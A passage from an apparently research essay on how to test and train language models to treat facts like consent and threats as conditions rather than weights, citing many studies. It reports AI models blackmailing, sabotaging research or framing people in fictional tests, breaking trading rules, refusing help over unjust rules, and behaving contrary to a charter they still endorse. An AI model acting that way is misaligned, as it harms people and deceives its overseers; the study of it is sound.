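Even away from the ends, the steps on a model's scale may be uneven, and transforming the ratings can then remove an interaction or create one. Taking logarithms to base 2 turns the original 4 and 8 into 2 and 3. The spare car halves the ratings to 2 and 4, which become 1 and 2, so the gap is 1 in both cases and the interaction disappears. The neighbour's 1 and 5 become 0 and about 2.3, a gap larger than 1, so an interaction appears where there was none. Researchers can't be sure that a model's ratings are on the right scale.

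The most important predictions don't depend on the scale. The two ratings are predicted to be equal with consent and different without it, and no transformation that preserves the order of the ratings can change that. The same is true for the woman who needs no help, and for the agreement that makes no difference once there is a threat. However, the tester has to show that the relevant difference is close to zero, which takes more data than failing to find a difference.

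To tell an attenuator from an opposing reason without trusting the scale, a tester needs a case with a very small objection. Suppose the owner would never notice that the car had gone, so the objection is worth only 1. The neighbour's need outweighs it, which makes taking the car the right thing to do. The spare car only halves the objection, so taking the car is still slightly wrong. Only an opposing reason can reverse the verdict, so the tester just needs to know whether the model judges the act right or wrong.

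Lazar prefers to avoid ratings because models strongly favour numbers that appear often in their training data. He would instead make a model choose between two statements many times and use the share of wins as the measure. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) applied this method to wrongs. The model read two numbered situations and answered only with the number of the morally worse one, and the researchers showed each pair in both orders. For the car, a tester could compare every version with the same list of other wrongs, from jumping a queue to burning down a shed, and see how high each version ranks.

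Shares of wins have floors and ceilings too. If a model always says burning down the shed is worse, that comparison can't show any difference between versions of the car story. Percentages can also create false interactions, since the same weight moves a probability near 50% much further than one near 100%. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), which tests how users' pressure changes moral verdicts, reduces this problem by using log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of one answer divided by the chance of the other. It calculates each effect for each order of the answers, then averages the two.

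Researchers can check the whole procedure on artificial judges before using it on a model. In their study of good and bad deeds, Zhang and colleagues programmed a judge that added exactly, so the slope relating summed to combined ratings should have been 1. Their procedure recovered 0.973. For a crossed set, researchers would also want an artificial judge that gates, to confirm that the analysis identifies each kind of judge correctly.

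### Wording and noise

Adding consent to a story usually also makes it longer and friendlier, so the best edits change very little. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) includes a pair that differs by one letter, in which someone cuts off an elder's beard either "to shame him" or "to shave him". Such closely matched pairs are hard to write. In Liga and colleagues' original collection, only 64% of the moral pairs had the same number of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads) in both versions.

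When a fact needs a sentence of its own, the comparison story should have a neutral sentence in the same place. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* uses this kind of control to study pressure from users. Instead of applying pressure, the user says that they have been looking at the question again that evening. In another condition, the user adds no remark, which shows how much any extra sentence changes the answer.

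Tone is easier to separate from content, because the owner can agree grudgingly or refuse warmly. He might sigh and tell her to take the car, or smile and say he'd rather she didn't. A model that responds to how pleasant the sentence sounds will judge her more leniently after the refusal than after the agreement.

The set also needs changes that should not affect the verdict, and changing a name or a place is not enough. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva rewrote forum posts and found that, for 37.9% of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same under surface edits but changed when the point of view changed. Each car story should therefore be told once by the woman and once by a bystander.

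The closest existing design shows how large the effect of wording can be. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) put nine models in charge of three simulated tasks. In one, a model monitors an industrial site where a chemical is leaking. Its instructions say to wait for legal review, but an engineer asks it to intervene immediately. The researchers crossed five paraphrases with five levels of harm, from a contained breach to a poisoned nature reserve and school, and with three conditions. One condition left the dilemma open, and the other two settled it, for instance by having a manager give permission to intervene.

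At one level of harm in one task, paraphrasing alone shifted Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of taking the action by 99 percentage points. Eight of the nine models had a spread of more than 50 points in at least one such case. Chance can't explain differences this large, because each paraphrase had 100 trials, which gives a sampling error of about 5 points for a rate near 50%. Libert and colleagues subtracted the variance expected from sampling before they scored each model's stability.

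The manager's permission works much like a disabler, since the instruction to wait no longer applies. The researchers' data could therefore show whether the amount of harm stops mattering once the manager has agreed. But they pooled all the trials in the settled conditions, because they expected neither harm nor wording to matter there. Settling a dilemma also changed both what the people involved wanted and what the rules allowed, so the result would not isolate the effect of the permission.

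In one of the failures they describe, from a task about a financial company's data policy, Claude Sonnet insisted on giving a customer specific details from internal documents, even after the legal team reported errors in them and the customer asked to read the policy online. The model may have missed that these facts removed the reason to disclose the details, or it may have given openness enough weight to disclose them anyway.

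Noise from wording matters more for a crossed set than for a single pair, because the interaction combines four ratings. If independent rewordings typically shift each rating by 2 points, they typically shift the interaction by 4, which is as large as the effect of consent in the example. Testers can reduce this noise by keeping the wording of all four stories the same except for the facts they vary, because anything the wording adds equally to all four ratings then cancels out. Averaging the results over 25 different wordings of the set cuts the remaining error to a fifth.

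The randomness setting needs to stay fixed too. In a separate test of insider trading, Libert and colleagues found that DeepSeek V3.1 broke the rules in 5.3% of trials at a setting of 0 and 53.3% at 0.6. Researchers who choose stories because they produce a striking pattern also need to confirm that pattern on new stories. Liga and colleagues warn that their early estimates were inflated because they measured components on the same pairs they had used to find them.

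### People's judgments as a standard

Human ratings show whether an edit matters as much as its author thinks. In one item from *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, a person always pays off debts before buying things for themselves. In the revised version, the person pays off debts before buying food for their children. People's average rating fell from 2.56 to −0.32, but a GPT-4 model's only went from 3.7 to 3.81. Without the human ratings, the model's rating might seem to have changed so little because the edit was trivial. This is one item and an old model, so it supports collecting human ratings more than it supports any claim about current models.

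People's verdicts also shift with the order and wording of cases, and *Do large language models rank moral values?* notes that researchers haven't settled whether these effects are larger in models than in people. Human participants should therefore read the same paraphrases and control stories as the models.

A crossed set needs less agreement among people than most moral tests do. Two readers may disagree about how bad it is to take a car for an hour and still agree that the owner's free consent removes the objection. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 evaluations of models' moral competence and found that 52 compared models' judgments with a reference standard, 28 measured consistency, and only 10 assessed whether a verdict was reasonable. They argue that reasonable people often disagree, so a single correct verdict may not exist. A crossed set largely avoids this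 problem because its score depends on how verdicts change from case to case. Kilov and colleagues also describe a bootstrapping problem, in which a model used to mark moral answers needs the competence the test is meant to measure. A crossed set avoids this because a program can calculate the interaction from the ratings.

People sometimes disagree about a fact's role, such as whether past drinking weakens a patient's claim to a kidney or is irrelevant, or whether a lie about reward points defeats consent. In such cases, a tester can write down several acceptable patterns in advance and check whether the model keeps to one of them across new stories.

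Averaging participants' ratings would be a mistake here, because the averages can suggest a role that no participant assigned. Suppose half the participants think a fact cancels the objection to taking the car, and rate the two versions 0 and 0. The other half think the fact is irrelevant and rate them 4 and 8. The averages are 2 and 4, the same pattern that an attenuator would produce by halving the objection.

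Repeated answers from one model can mislead in the same way. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), summarising Haas and colleagues' roadmap, describes one difficulty: models can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives. If a model applied one perspective in half its answers and another in the rest, averaging them would make it seem to weaken a reason, even though it either kept or cancelled the reason in every answer. Researchers should therefore look at the spread of answers as well as the average. As an additional check, they should ask for all the verdicts in a set within one conversation where possible.

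### Contrast sets, ladders and importance scores

Testing models on small, meaningful edits is an established method. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed that test builders slightly edit some of their items, usually so that the correct answer changes. One item asks whether a remark that school uniforms emphasise social divisions supports or opposes the claim that uniforms should be worn. Changing "worn" to "banned" reverses the answer. A model counts as consistent only if it gets the original item and all its edited versions right. The researchers edited ten existing tests, and models scored up to 25% lower on the edited items than on the originals.

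Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that a contrast set can show that a model has drawn the line in the wrong place, but can't confirm that the line is right. An additive judge could pass a contrast set about consent, just as it could give the right yes-or-no answers about the extorted promise. Including all the combinations and asking for graded answers makes passing much harder for such a judge. Gardner and colleagues' advice to have experts write the edits, without targeting a particular model's mistakes, applies equally to crossed sets.

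Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, varied the strength of a single consideration in much finer steps. They took statements about the world, on topics such as personal finances, politics and human well-being, and had Claude Opus 4.6 write six variations on each. With the original, this gave seven versions ordered from least to most desirable. Models then chose between each version and each of 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair. If a model prefers a good outcome to some alternative, it should prefer an even better version of that outcome at least as often.

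The score is the percentage of seven-point curves in which the share of wins never falls from one step to the next. Lazar's essay instead describes it as the percentage that break the order. With 100 ladders and 30 fixed statements, each model produces 3,000 curves. Opus 4.6 with reasoning scored highest, at 80.1%, and GPT-5.4 with reasoning scored 58.6%. GLM-4.5 Base, which was trained only to predict text, scored 10.1%. When models compared the steps of a ladder directly, they chose the better step about 97% of the time, so they mostly agreed with the order, although their curves did not always follow it.

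This score partly rewards models for not responding to the steps, because a flat curve passes. A model that always picks the fixed statement, however good the ladder's outcome becomes, never shows a fall. Ajayi and colleagues observe that Opus 4.6's average curves were notably flat. With reasoning, only 58% of its curves had a statistically reliable upward trend, the lowest share of any model. The share for GLM-4.5 Base was 87.4%. The researchers scored GLM-4.5 Base from its probabilities instead of repeated choices, so it probably had fewer exact ties and more tiny dips that counted as failures.

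It is also difficult to write ladders in which each step changes only the intended property. When GPT-5.5 checked 146 ladders for this, nine clearly passed, 22 clearly failed, and the other 115 were inconclusive but could stay in the set. The final 100 included three ladders on personal freedom and one on religion, so the finding that models were least coherent on those subjects rests on four ladders.

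A ladder that varies one property can't separate the three views of models, since an additive judge and a gating judge would both produce a rising curve. The models were also choosing between states of the world, not judging acts or people. But a tester could run the same ladder twice, with and without a second fact. If the ladder had seven levels of harm to the car's owner, the neighbour's need should lower the whole curve evenly, the spare car should make it less steep, and free consent should make it flat. The tester would then compare slopes, since a flat curve is the correct answer under consent.

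By contrast, *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) gives each fact a fixed label. It examines how models' judgments change as a story unfolds. Its moral part uses 100 forum posts about personal conflicts. Another model divided each post into details, labelled each detail "in isolation" as favourable to the writer, unfavourable or neutral, and gave it a single importance score from 1 (minor) to 5 (decisive).

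These labels give the information an additive judge would use. Suppose a post says "he told me I could take the car" and later "I had threatened him". Taken alone, the first detail is favourable and the second unfavourable, and both might score 5. No label records that the threat cancels the permission. A pure intensifier, such as an empty street, would probably be labelled neutral and minor, although it can greatly strengthen another reason. The instructions distinguish excuses from justifications but put both in the same category, and either can be favourable.

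Samanta and colleagues used the labels mainly to describe when each kind of evidence appeared, and didn't intend them to test moral reasoning. Their main moral result is that seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters were less inclined to find the writer at fault when they talked with a simulated writer than when they simply received the same details one by one. Whether the writer was neutral, apologetic or defensive made no significant difference to the final verdict. The forum judged only 14 of the 100 writers to be at fault, so the results for those cases are uncertain, but they are still a good reason to keep the form of the conversation the same throughout a crossed set.

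Revealing details one at a time could also help. An additive judge changes its verdict by the same amount when it learns that the owner agreed, whatever it already knows. A judge that treats consent as a condition should change its verdict a lot if it hasn't heard about a threat, and not at all if it has.

### Results that would support each view

Ratings alone can't test the view that models recognise defeaters but don't act on them, so one more task is needed. Suppose a model runs a car-sharing service and decides whether to release the key. For each story, the tester asks in separate conversations whether the owner's agreement gives the woman permission, how wrong it would be for her to take the car, and whether to release the key.

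| Test | Adds up details | Uses considerations competently | Recognises defeaters but doesn't act on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free consent, low and high harm | Lowers wrongness equally | Makes harm irrelevant | Model says consent settles it but still withholds the key when harm is high |
| Consent after a threat | Still counts in her favour | Counts for nothing | Model says consent is void but still releases the key more often |
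| Intensifier with no underlying reason | Changes the rating | Changes nothing | Not a test of this view |
| Unpleasant but irrelevant detail | Makes the verdict harsher | Changes nothing | Not a test of this view |

The key example also addresses a problem in the study of requests to get around bad rules, where a model might refuse because of a danger unrelated to the rule. In every version of the story, general caution about car theft would make a model less likely to release the key. The tester can remove this effect by comparing how much agreement matters with and without a threat, as long as the model doesn't refuse every time.

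The results could well differ from fact to fact. Consent and threats appear together in many laws, novels and advice columns, so a model might treat consent as a condition but still add up details about fault or family ties. It might also have learned that "agreed" and "threatened" cancel out without understanding conditions in general.

Invented conditions would test for that. In a fictional village, an owner lends a car by hanging a blue tag on the key, and the tag doesn't count if anyone else hung it. Blue tags have no moral associations in ordinary text, so a model can't rely on how good or bad they sound. If the harm to the owner stops affecting the model's judgment when he hung the tag, and affects it again when his neighbour hung it, the model is applying a condition it has only just learned.

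## What training could make the distinction reliable

Developers shape a model's moral judgments mainly in two ways. In fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Neither method can teach a distinction that the examples or scores don't reflect. If a model that adds up considerations would earn the same score as one that treats consent as a condition, training may produce either one.

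### Rewarding differences between cases

Suppose developers reward a model for each correct verdict on whether it was wrong for a woman to take a man's car. The stories vary in whether he agreed and how much harm he suffered. An additive judge starts at 4, adds 2 if the harm was high, subtracts 7 if he agreed, and calls the act wrong if the total is above 0. A gating judge counts the harm only if he refused.

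| Story | Correct verdict | Gating judge | Additive judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| He refused, low harm | Wrong | 4 | 4 |
| He refused, high harm | Wrong | 8 | 6 |
| He agreed, low harm | Not wrong | 0 | −3 |
| He agreed, high harm | Not wrong | 0 | −1 |

Both judges get all four verdicts right and earn the full reward. The additive judge would give a wrong verdict if the harm added more than 3 points, because it would then condemn her even though he agreed. But including such stories in the training might only increase the weight for agreement. Rewarding the model only when all four verdicts are right wouldn't help either, because the additive judge already gets all four right.

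The reward has to depend on how the ratings differ across the set. Let *A* be the share of correct verdicts. Let *g*₀ be the gap between the high-harm and low-harm ratings without the added fact, and *g*₁ the gap with it. One possible reward for the whole set is

*R* = *A* × max(0, 1 − |*g*₁/*g*₀ − *ρ*|)

where *ρ* is the correct ratio of the two gaps, and *R* is 0 if *g*₀ is not positive. For free consent, *ρ* is 0, because the harm should stop mattering. For a separate opposing reason, such as a neighbour's need for a doctor, *ρ* is 1.

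The gating judge has gaps of 4 and 0, so it scores 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. The additive judge has gaps of 2 and 2, a ratio of 1, so it scores 1 × (1 − 1) = 0 despite its perfect verdicts. A model with gaps of 4 and 1 would score 0.75, so training can reward gradual progress. Training also needs sets about the neighbour, because otherwise a model could get a full score by letting any added fact cancel the objection.

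The reward has weaknesses. On a scale that stops at 0, the additive judge's −3 and −1 would both become 0, and the judge would get the full reward. Coerced consent also needs an extra penalty. Agreement obtained by a threat should leave both ratings unchanged, but an additive judge lowers both by the same amount, which doesn't change the gap. Because all four answers share one reward, a single careless rating also lowers the reward for three good ones.

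Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) tested training on edited pairs in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They had people edit film reviews just enough to turn praise into criticism or the reverse. Programs trained only on the original reviews did badly on the edited ones, partly because they relied on words that tended to accompany praise or criticism. Training on both versions reduced the problem. Similar pairs could teach a language model to ignore a bad smell in a moral dilemma. But each review was labeled separately, so a program could still succeed by adding up weights for the right words.

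### Pairs of artificial worlds

The closest experiment to a set-level reward, *NormWorlds-CF* (Zhang, 2026), uses artificial worlds made of facts, rules and priorities between rules. In one example, Alice is an apprentice taking part in an emergency rescue. One rule forbids apprentices to enter an archive, but another permits entry in an emergency rescue and takes priority, so Alice may enter. A solver, a program that applies the rules mechanically, works out this answer and records which rule overrode the other, so no language model does any of the marking.

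Each world comes with four edited versions:

- The same facts and rules appear in a different order, and the answer stays the same.
- Irrelevant facts or rules appear, and the answer stays the same.
- A supporting fact changes. Without the emergency, Alice may not enter.
- A priority changes. If neither rule ranks higher, the conflict has no resolution.

These 270 families of worlds give 1,080 pairs, each with an original and an edited version. Before using reinforcement learning, Zhang fine-tuned models on three kinds of solver output: verdicts, proofs that name the deciding rules, and rejections of wrong answers. A correct rejection had to identify the type of mistake and the evidence against the answer.

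| Trained on | Verdicts correct | Proofs correct | Rejections correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Verdicts and proofs | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Verdicts, proofs and rejections | 98% | 97% | 95% |

A model can learn to give perfect verdicts without learning to explain why a tempting alternative is wrong. The model trained only on verdicts scored zero on these explanations, but that score understates what it understood, because it had never practised them and every part of an answer had to be right. It filled in one of the required parts correctly 56% of the time.

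In the reinforcement learning stage, the model read an original world and an edited one, then recorded the type of edit and the changes to the answer, to the facts and rules supporting it, and to which arguments succeeded. The model wrote several records for each pair, and training favoured those whose reward was above the group's average. If all the records earned the same reward, the model learned nothing from that pair.

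Zhang compared three rewards. An answer-only reward checked whether the model correctly described the change in the answer. An exact reward gave most of its credit for a completely correct record. A partial-credit reward also gave some credit for correctly identifying whether an edit should matter, even if the model named the wrong type, and penalised it for confusing edits that matter with edits that don't. The table shows the average results of three training runs with a 4-billion-parameter model, on new worlds of the same kinds.

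| | Exact | Answer-only | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named the type of edit | 60.8% | 54.0% | 59.4% |
| Knew whether the edit should matter | 79.0% | 70.3% | 78.1% |
| Described the change in the answer | 61.0% | 74.3% | 74.7% |
| Described the change in support | 56.2% | 59.7% | 62.1% |
| Described every change correctly | 43.1% | 43.5% | 44.3% |
| Training groups with no difference in reward | 44% | 32% | 11% |

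With the answer-only reward, the model learned to report relevant changes more often, even when an edit had only added something irrelevant. A model trained this way on moral cases might learn that any mention of a threat must change the verdict. Partial credit improved the model's ability to describe answers just as much, with little of this side effect. But the three rewards produced almost the same share of fully correct descriptions, so the overall benefit was modest.

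The results for a model with 1.7 billion parameters are weaker. It named the type of edit correctly 33.8% of the time after training with partial credit, compared with 24.2% after more training on the exact reward. Guessing would give 25%, since the four types were equally common. Zhang's counts also imply that all 81 correct answers after partial-credit training were about edits that changed something, and that the model never correctly named either kind of irrelevant edit. Recognising that a fact has no bearing on a case is a basic part of moral judgment.

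The gains also didn't transfer well. On worlds with new structures, such as chains of priorities, the small model named the type of edit correctly 25.8% of the time with either reward, about the same as guessing. But partial credit reduced how often the model confused relevant with irrelevant edits, from 66.7% to 57.1%. Zhang tested only the artificial worlds and describes transfer as an open problem.

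Even perfect results would cover only part of the distinction between reasons, enablers and intensifiers. A rule in these worlds applies when all its preconditions hold, so a reason and its enablers have the same status, as they do in the atomist's full reason. Rules have ranks but no weights, so no fact can act as an intensifier. The model also sees both worlds side by side and describes how they differ, which is easier than judging each one correctly on its own. GPT-5-mini, for example, usually recognised that a new fact weakened a conclusion but often gave the old answer anyway.

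### Rewarding good reasoning

A different approach rewards the model's reasoning as well as its verdict. Developers write a list of criteria, called a rubric, and usually have another model check each answer against it. For a coerced promise, one criterion could require the answer to say that the promise has no moral force because it was made under threat, instead of weighing the threat against the promise. The model would then learn to state the role of each fact.

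Who writes the criteria affects what a model can learn from them. Zhu and Lazar found 5,181 pairs in which a philosopher and a model had written closely related criteria for the same case, and checked the same answers against both. The answers met 81.4% of the philosophers' criteria and 89.4% of the models'. Easier criteria are not necessarily worse, but a model learns less from them, because rewarding a criterion changes little if nearly every answer meets it. After two models had rewritten 4,581 of the philosophers' positive criteria in more general terms, two small models both met 3,780 of them.

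Zhu and Lazar also point out that rubrics of this kind don't test whether a recommendation follows from the reasoning before it. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) describes a reward that tries to cover this. The model plays a repeated game in which two players choose whether to cooperate, and its reward is

*R* = *R*(game) + 0.5 × *R*(reasoning)

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores the reasoning from 0 to 4, partly on whether it supports the action taken. A model could earn these points by choosing an action first and then writing an argument for it. Another criterion is consistency with deontology, the family of moral theories centred on duties, so good reasoning that isn't deontological might lose points. The researchers had not checked the scores against human moral judgments.

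In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) of Google DeepMind tested whether training a model to argue well improves its judgment. They took 156 dilemmas between two conflicting duties from four classic novels. A solver confirmed that no action could fulfil both duties, though it could not represent one duty as outweighing the other. For each dilemma, a small model, Gemma-4 4B, wrote eight arguments based on an assigned ethical theory. It then compared them in pairs for logic, persuasiveness and how well they dealt with opposing views, and earned a larger reward for the arguments it rated higher.

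| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Took the narrator's side from both perspectives | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Chose the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive, used words like "must" and "should" more often in its arguments, and gave more stable verdicts, but by the other measures its judgment was no better or slightly worse. The study tested only one small model, which acted as its own judge, and training with an independent judge might have had a different effect. The results still show that a model can learn to sound like a good moral reasoner without becoming one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines the same risk in rubric training, including for medical questions.

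Developers could reduce the problem by rewarding a model for a stated reason only if its verdict depends on that reason. Suppose a model approves a kidney transplant and cites the donor's consent. The developers would remove the consent from the story and ask again in a new conversation. If the model still approved, it would earn nothing for mentioning consent. This check would help because a model could write a fluent explanation for any verdict, even one that didn't depend on the reasons it cited.

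### Explaining the reasons behind rules

Developers also train models on documents that explain why certain conduct is right. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for its model Claude that describes factors for Claude to "weigh" in reaching "holistic judgments". Anthropic tries to explain its thinking in the document, which it uses in training, and expects the explanations to make good values more likely. Such a document could explain why a promise made under threat carries no weight. The word "weigh" alone wouldn't convey this, since a model could take it to mean that every factor has some weight.

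The best evidence for this approach comes from Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*. They tested models in fictional situations that offered a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. After training on about 10,000 similar cases in which an AI behaved well, it still misbehaved 15% of the time. The rate fell to about 3% when the training answers also discussed the ethics of the choice.

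Training on 3 million tokens of advice to people facing ethical dilemmas worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of cases resembling the test. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. These results suggest that explanations help a model apply what it has learned to new situations. However, the answers that gave reasons may also have been better in other ways, which could explain part of the improvement.

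The tests don't show whether the models learned when a reason stops counting. Blackmail was wrong in every version, so a model could have passed by always giving the same heavy weight to the reasons against it. The training could even have encouraged models to give weight to a reason that no longer counts. To produce the best answers for the cases resembling the test, Kutasov and colleagues told a model to speak out against unjust rules while "ultimately defaulting to humans to make the final decision", then removed this instruction and trained the model on the answers. Deferring to humans may be right for an AI that is considering breaking its own rules. But if the habit spread to requests from users, the model might criticise an unjust rule and still refuse to help, as many models did in the study of blind refusal. The researchers did not test for this.

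*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) found that training on documents is fragile. It used an invented charter for assigning crews to trading voyages. A crew qualifies only if it is skilled enough, has made fewer than three voyages that week and has any required speciality. Further rules determine which qualified crew is assigned, and price is never a factor. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens about the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which the correct crew under the charter was also the cheapest.

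When the charter's choice was not the cheapest crew, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then repeated the training with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favour the cheapest crew over the charter's choice. After this training, the model followed the charter 13% of the time, but in conversation it described and endorsed the charter about as often as before.

The experiment also included a test similar to the one for gates and weights. Before the conflicting examples were added, making the charter's choice more expensive hardly affected how often the model chose it. Afterwards, the model followed the charter less often as the price difference grew. The charter had worked much like a gate that made price irrelevant, and then it became a weight to balance against price. A very heavy fixed weight could also explain the earlier pattern, but in either case a few contrary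 examples undid it.

The models also had trouble with rules they had only read about. In another experiment, the later examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time when it had read about the charter and 19% when it hadn't. For Gemma-3-27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. The improvement was smaller when the documents described those two clauses without worked examples. So a model that has read why threats cancel promises may not apply the same idea to fraud unless it has seen examples.

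OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports similarly discouraging results. OpenAI trained one model on 230,000 documents about fictional AIs that chose well, and another on documents about AIs that chose badly. After both models had learned to reason through maths and coding problems, they behaved about equally well on tasks that required them to act. OpenAI did not try documents that set out a model's own rules, so the result is weaker evidence against training on explained principles than against training on stories.

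In both the more hopeful and the more sceptical studies, explanations work best when combined with matching examples. For duress and consent, developers could write documents that explain why coerced agreement doesn't count, then train on crossed sets that show it. They would also need to search the rest of the training data for answers that give such agreement any weight, because even a few might undo the effect.

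### Keeping the reasons outside the model

In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) propose a system that doesn't rely on a language model to combine reasons. A separate moral module uses explicit rules, based on Horty's logic, to work out which kinds of action are permissible. The language model then chooses an action of one of those kinds, and a guard blocks any action that isn't permissible. A moral advisor, such as a supervisor or an expert committee, corrects the rules when the system makes a mistake.

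In their example, an AI therapist starts with a rule to protect private information and a higher-ranked rule to do what the patient asks. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. His location is private, so the system does nothing. The advisor objects that it should have reported the danger, and the system adds a rule to report foreseeable harm, ranked above privacy. Later the patient sends the same message but asks the therapist not to intervene. The rules don't rank his wish against the danger, so reporting and staying silent are both permissible, and the language model chooses between them.

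Jahn and colleagues describe a system that learns rules people can read, question and correct. If it treats a threat as just another consideration, someone can find the faulty rule. But its theory contains rules and rankings, without Horty's rules that exclude other rules. It can represent one reason outweighing another, but to handle a coerced promise it would need an exclusion rule or a rule that counts only free promises. The rankings also have no degrees, so the system can't represent an empty street as making a person's need more pressing.

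Each correction could also apply too broadly. Once the therapist's mistake is corrected, reporting harm outranks privacy whenever both rules apply, even when the harm is slight and the private information is very sensitive. The corrections also give the system the advisor's moral views. Explicit rules make those views easier to challenge, but they don't settle whose views the system should follow.

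So far there is little experimental evidence. Jahn and colleagues illustrate GRACE with the therapist example and mention two early implementations, but they have not yet fully evaluated it. Dargasz, one of GRACE's designers, reports promising first tests of a related system for the delivery robot that must cross a bridge. The robot used corrections to learn duties such as rescuing people from the water, and then acted on them. However, a program with its own rules acted as the moral judge. The tests therefore show that the robot can learn a consistent set of rules from feedback, but they don't show whether it could learn from people who disagree or give vague answers.

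An explicit theory also can't correct mistakes in the facts it is given. Someone or something must first decide whether "fine, take it" in a chat message is consent, a joke or surrender to pressure. If a language model makes that decision, it can still confuse reasons, background conditions and intensifiers before the theory is applied.

### False claims of consent

A model that treats consent as a condition may be easier to manipulate. If a user falsely says that the owner agreed to lend the car, a model that adds up considerations and gives agreement a small weight becomes a little more lenient. A model that treats consent as a condition drops its objection completely if it accepts the claim. The model that De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained accepted users' framing more often as it became more decisive, so better arguments alone don't protect against this manipulation.

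Training should therefore teach the model to distinguish a fact of the story from a claim made by someone who benefits from it. Suppose the model assigns a 75% probability to the woman's claim that the owner agreed. One simple approach is to multiply the objection by the 25% chance that the claim is false. Objections of 4 and 8 become 1 and 2, so the harm still matters, and *ρ* should be 0.25 instead of 0. A model trained only on stories whose narrator reports the owner's consent might wrongly ignore the harm here too.

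When the patient in GRACE asks the therapist not to intervene, his request normally shows that he doesn't want intervention, so the system has good grounds to apply its rule about wishes. A borrower who says "the owner told me I could", however, is only giving evidence about someone else's consent. Training could include both kinds of statement and reward the model for checking with the owner when it can, especially if a mistake would do serious harm.

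### Tests to keep out of training

A model trained on thousands of crossed sets may learn what the answers usually look like without learning how conditions work, so developers need tests that differ from the training in several ways.

| Kept for testing | Possible training cases | Possible test cases | Shortcut the test could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| New features | Threats that cancel consent | Consent from someone who is too confused to understand | Reacting to the word "threatened" |
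| New areas of life | Borrowed cars and promises | Surgery, tenancies and medical records | Memorising rules about cars |
| Second-order cases | Real threats against the owner | A toy gun, or a threat against a passer-by | Letting every threat cancel consent |
| Actions | Ratings of what someone did | Releasing a car key or sending a patient's file | Changing verdicts but not conduct |
| Form of the answer | Numbers on a scale | Choices between cases, or written advice | Learning a pattern of numbers |

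The invented blue tags on car keys would make the test with new features harder, because the model would have to apply a condition it had never read about. Each test also needs cases in which the new fact is irrelevant or has a weight of its own, scored separately from the rest. In NormWorlds-CF, the small model identified none of the irrelevant edits, which a single accuracy figure would have hidden.

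To find out whether a set-level reward helps, researchers should train a second copy of the model on the same stories for the same number of steps, but reward each verdict separately. Otherwise, an improvement might come from extra practice with moral cases. They should also repeat the tests after the model's later training, since Baines and colleagues found that a few conflicting examples could reverse a model's behavior without changing what it said.

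Someone also has to choose the value of *ρ* for each set, and some of those choices are moral judgments. Where people disagree about a fact's role, as with past drinking in the kidney cases, developers could leave the case out of training or reward any defensible pattern that the model applies consistently. If they rewarded only their own view, a high score on the kidney cases would show that the model had learned their view of past drinking.
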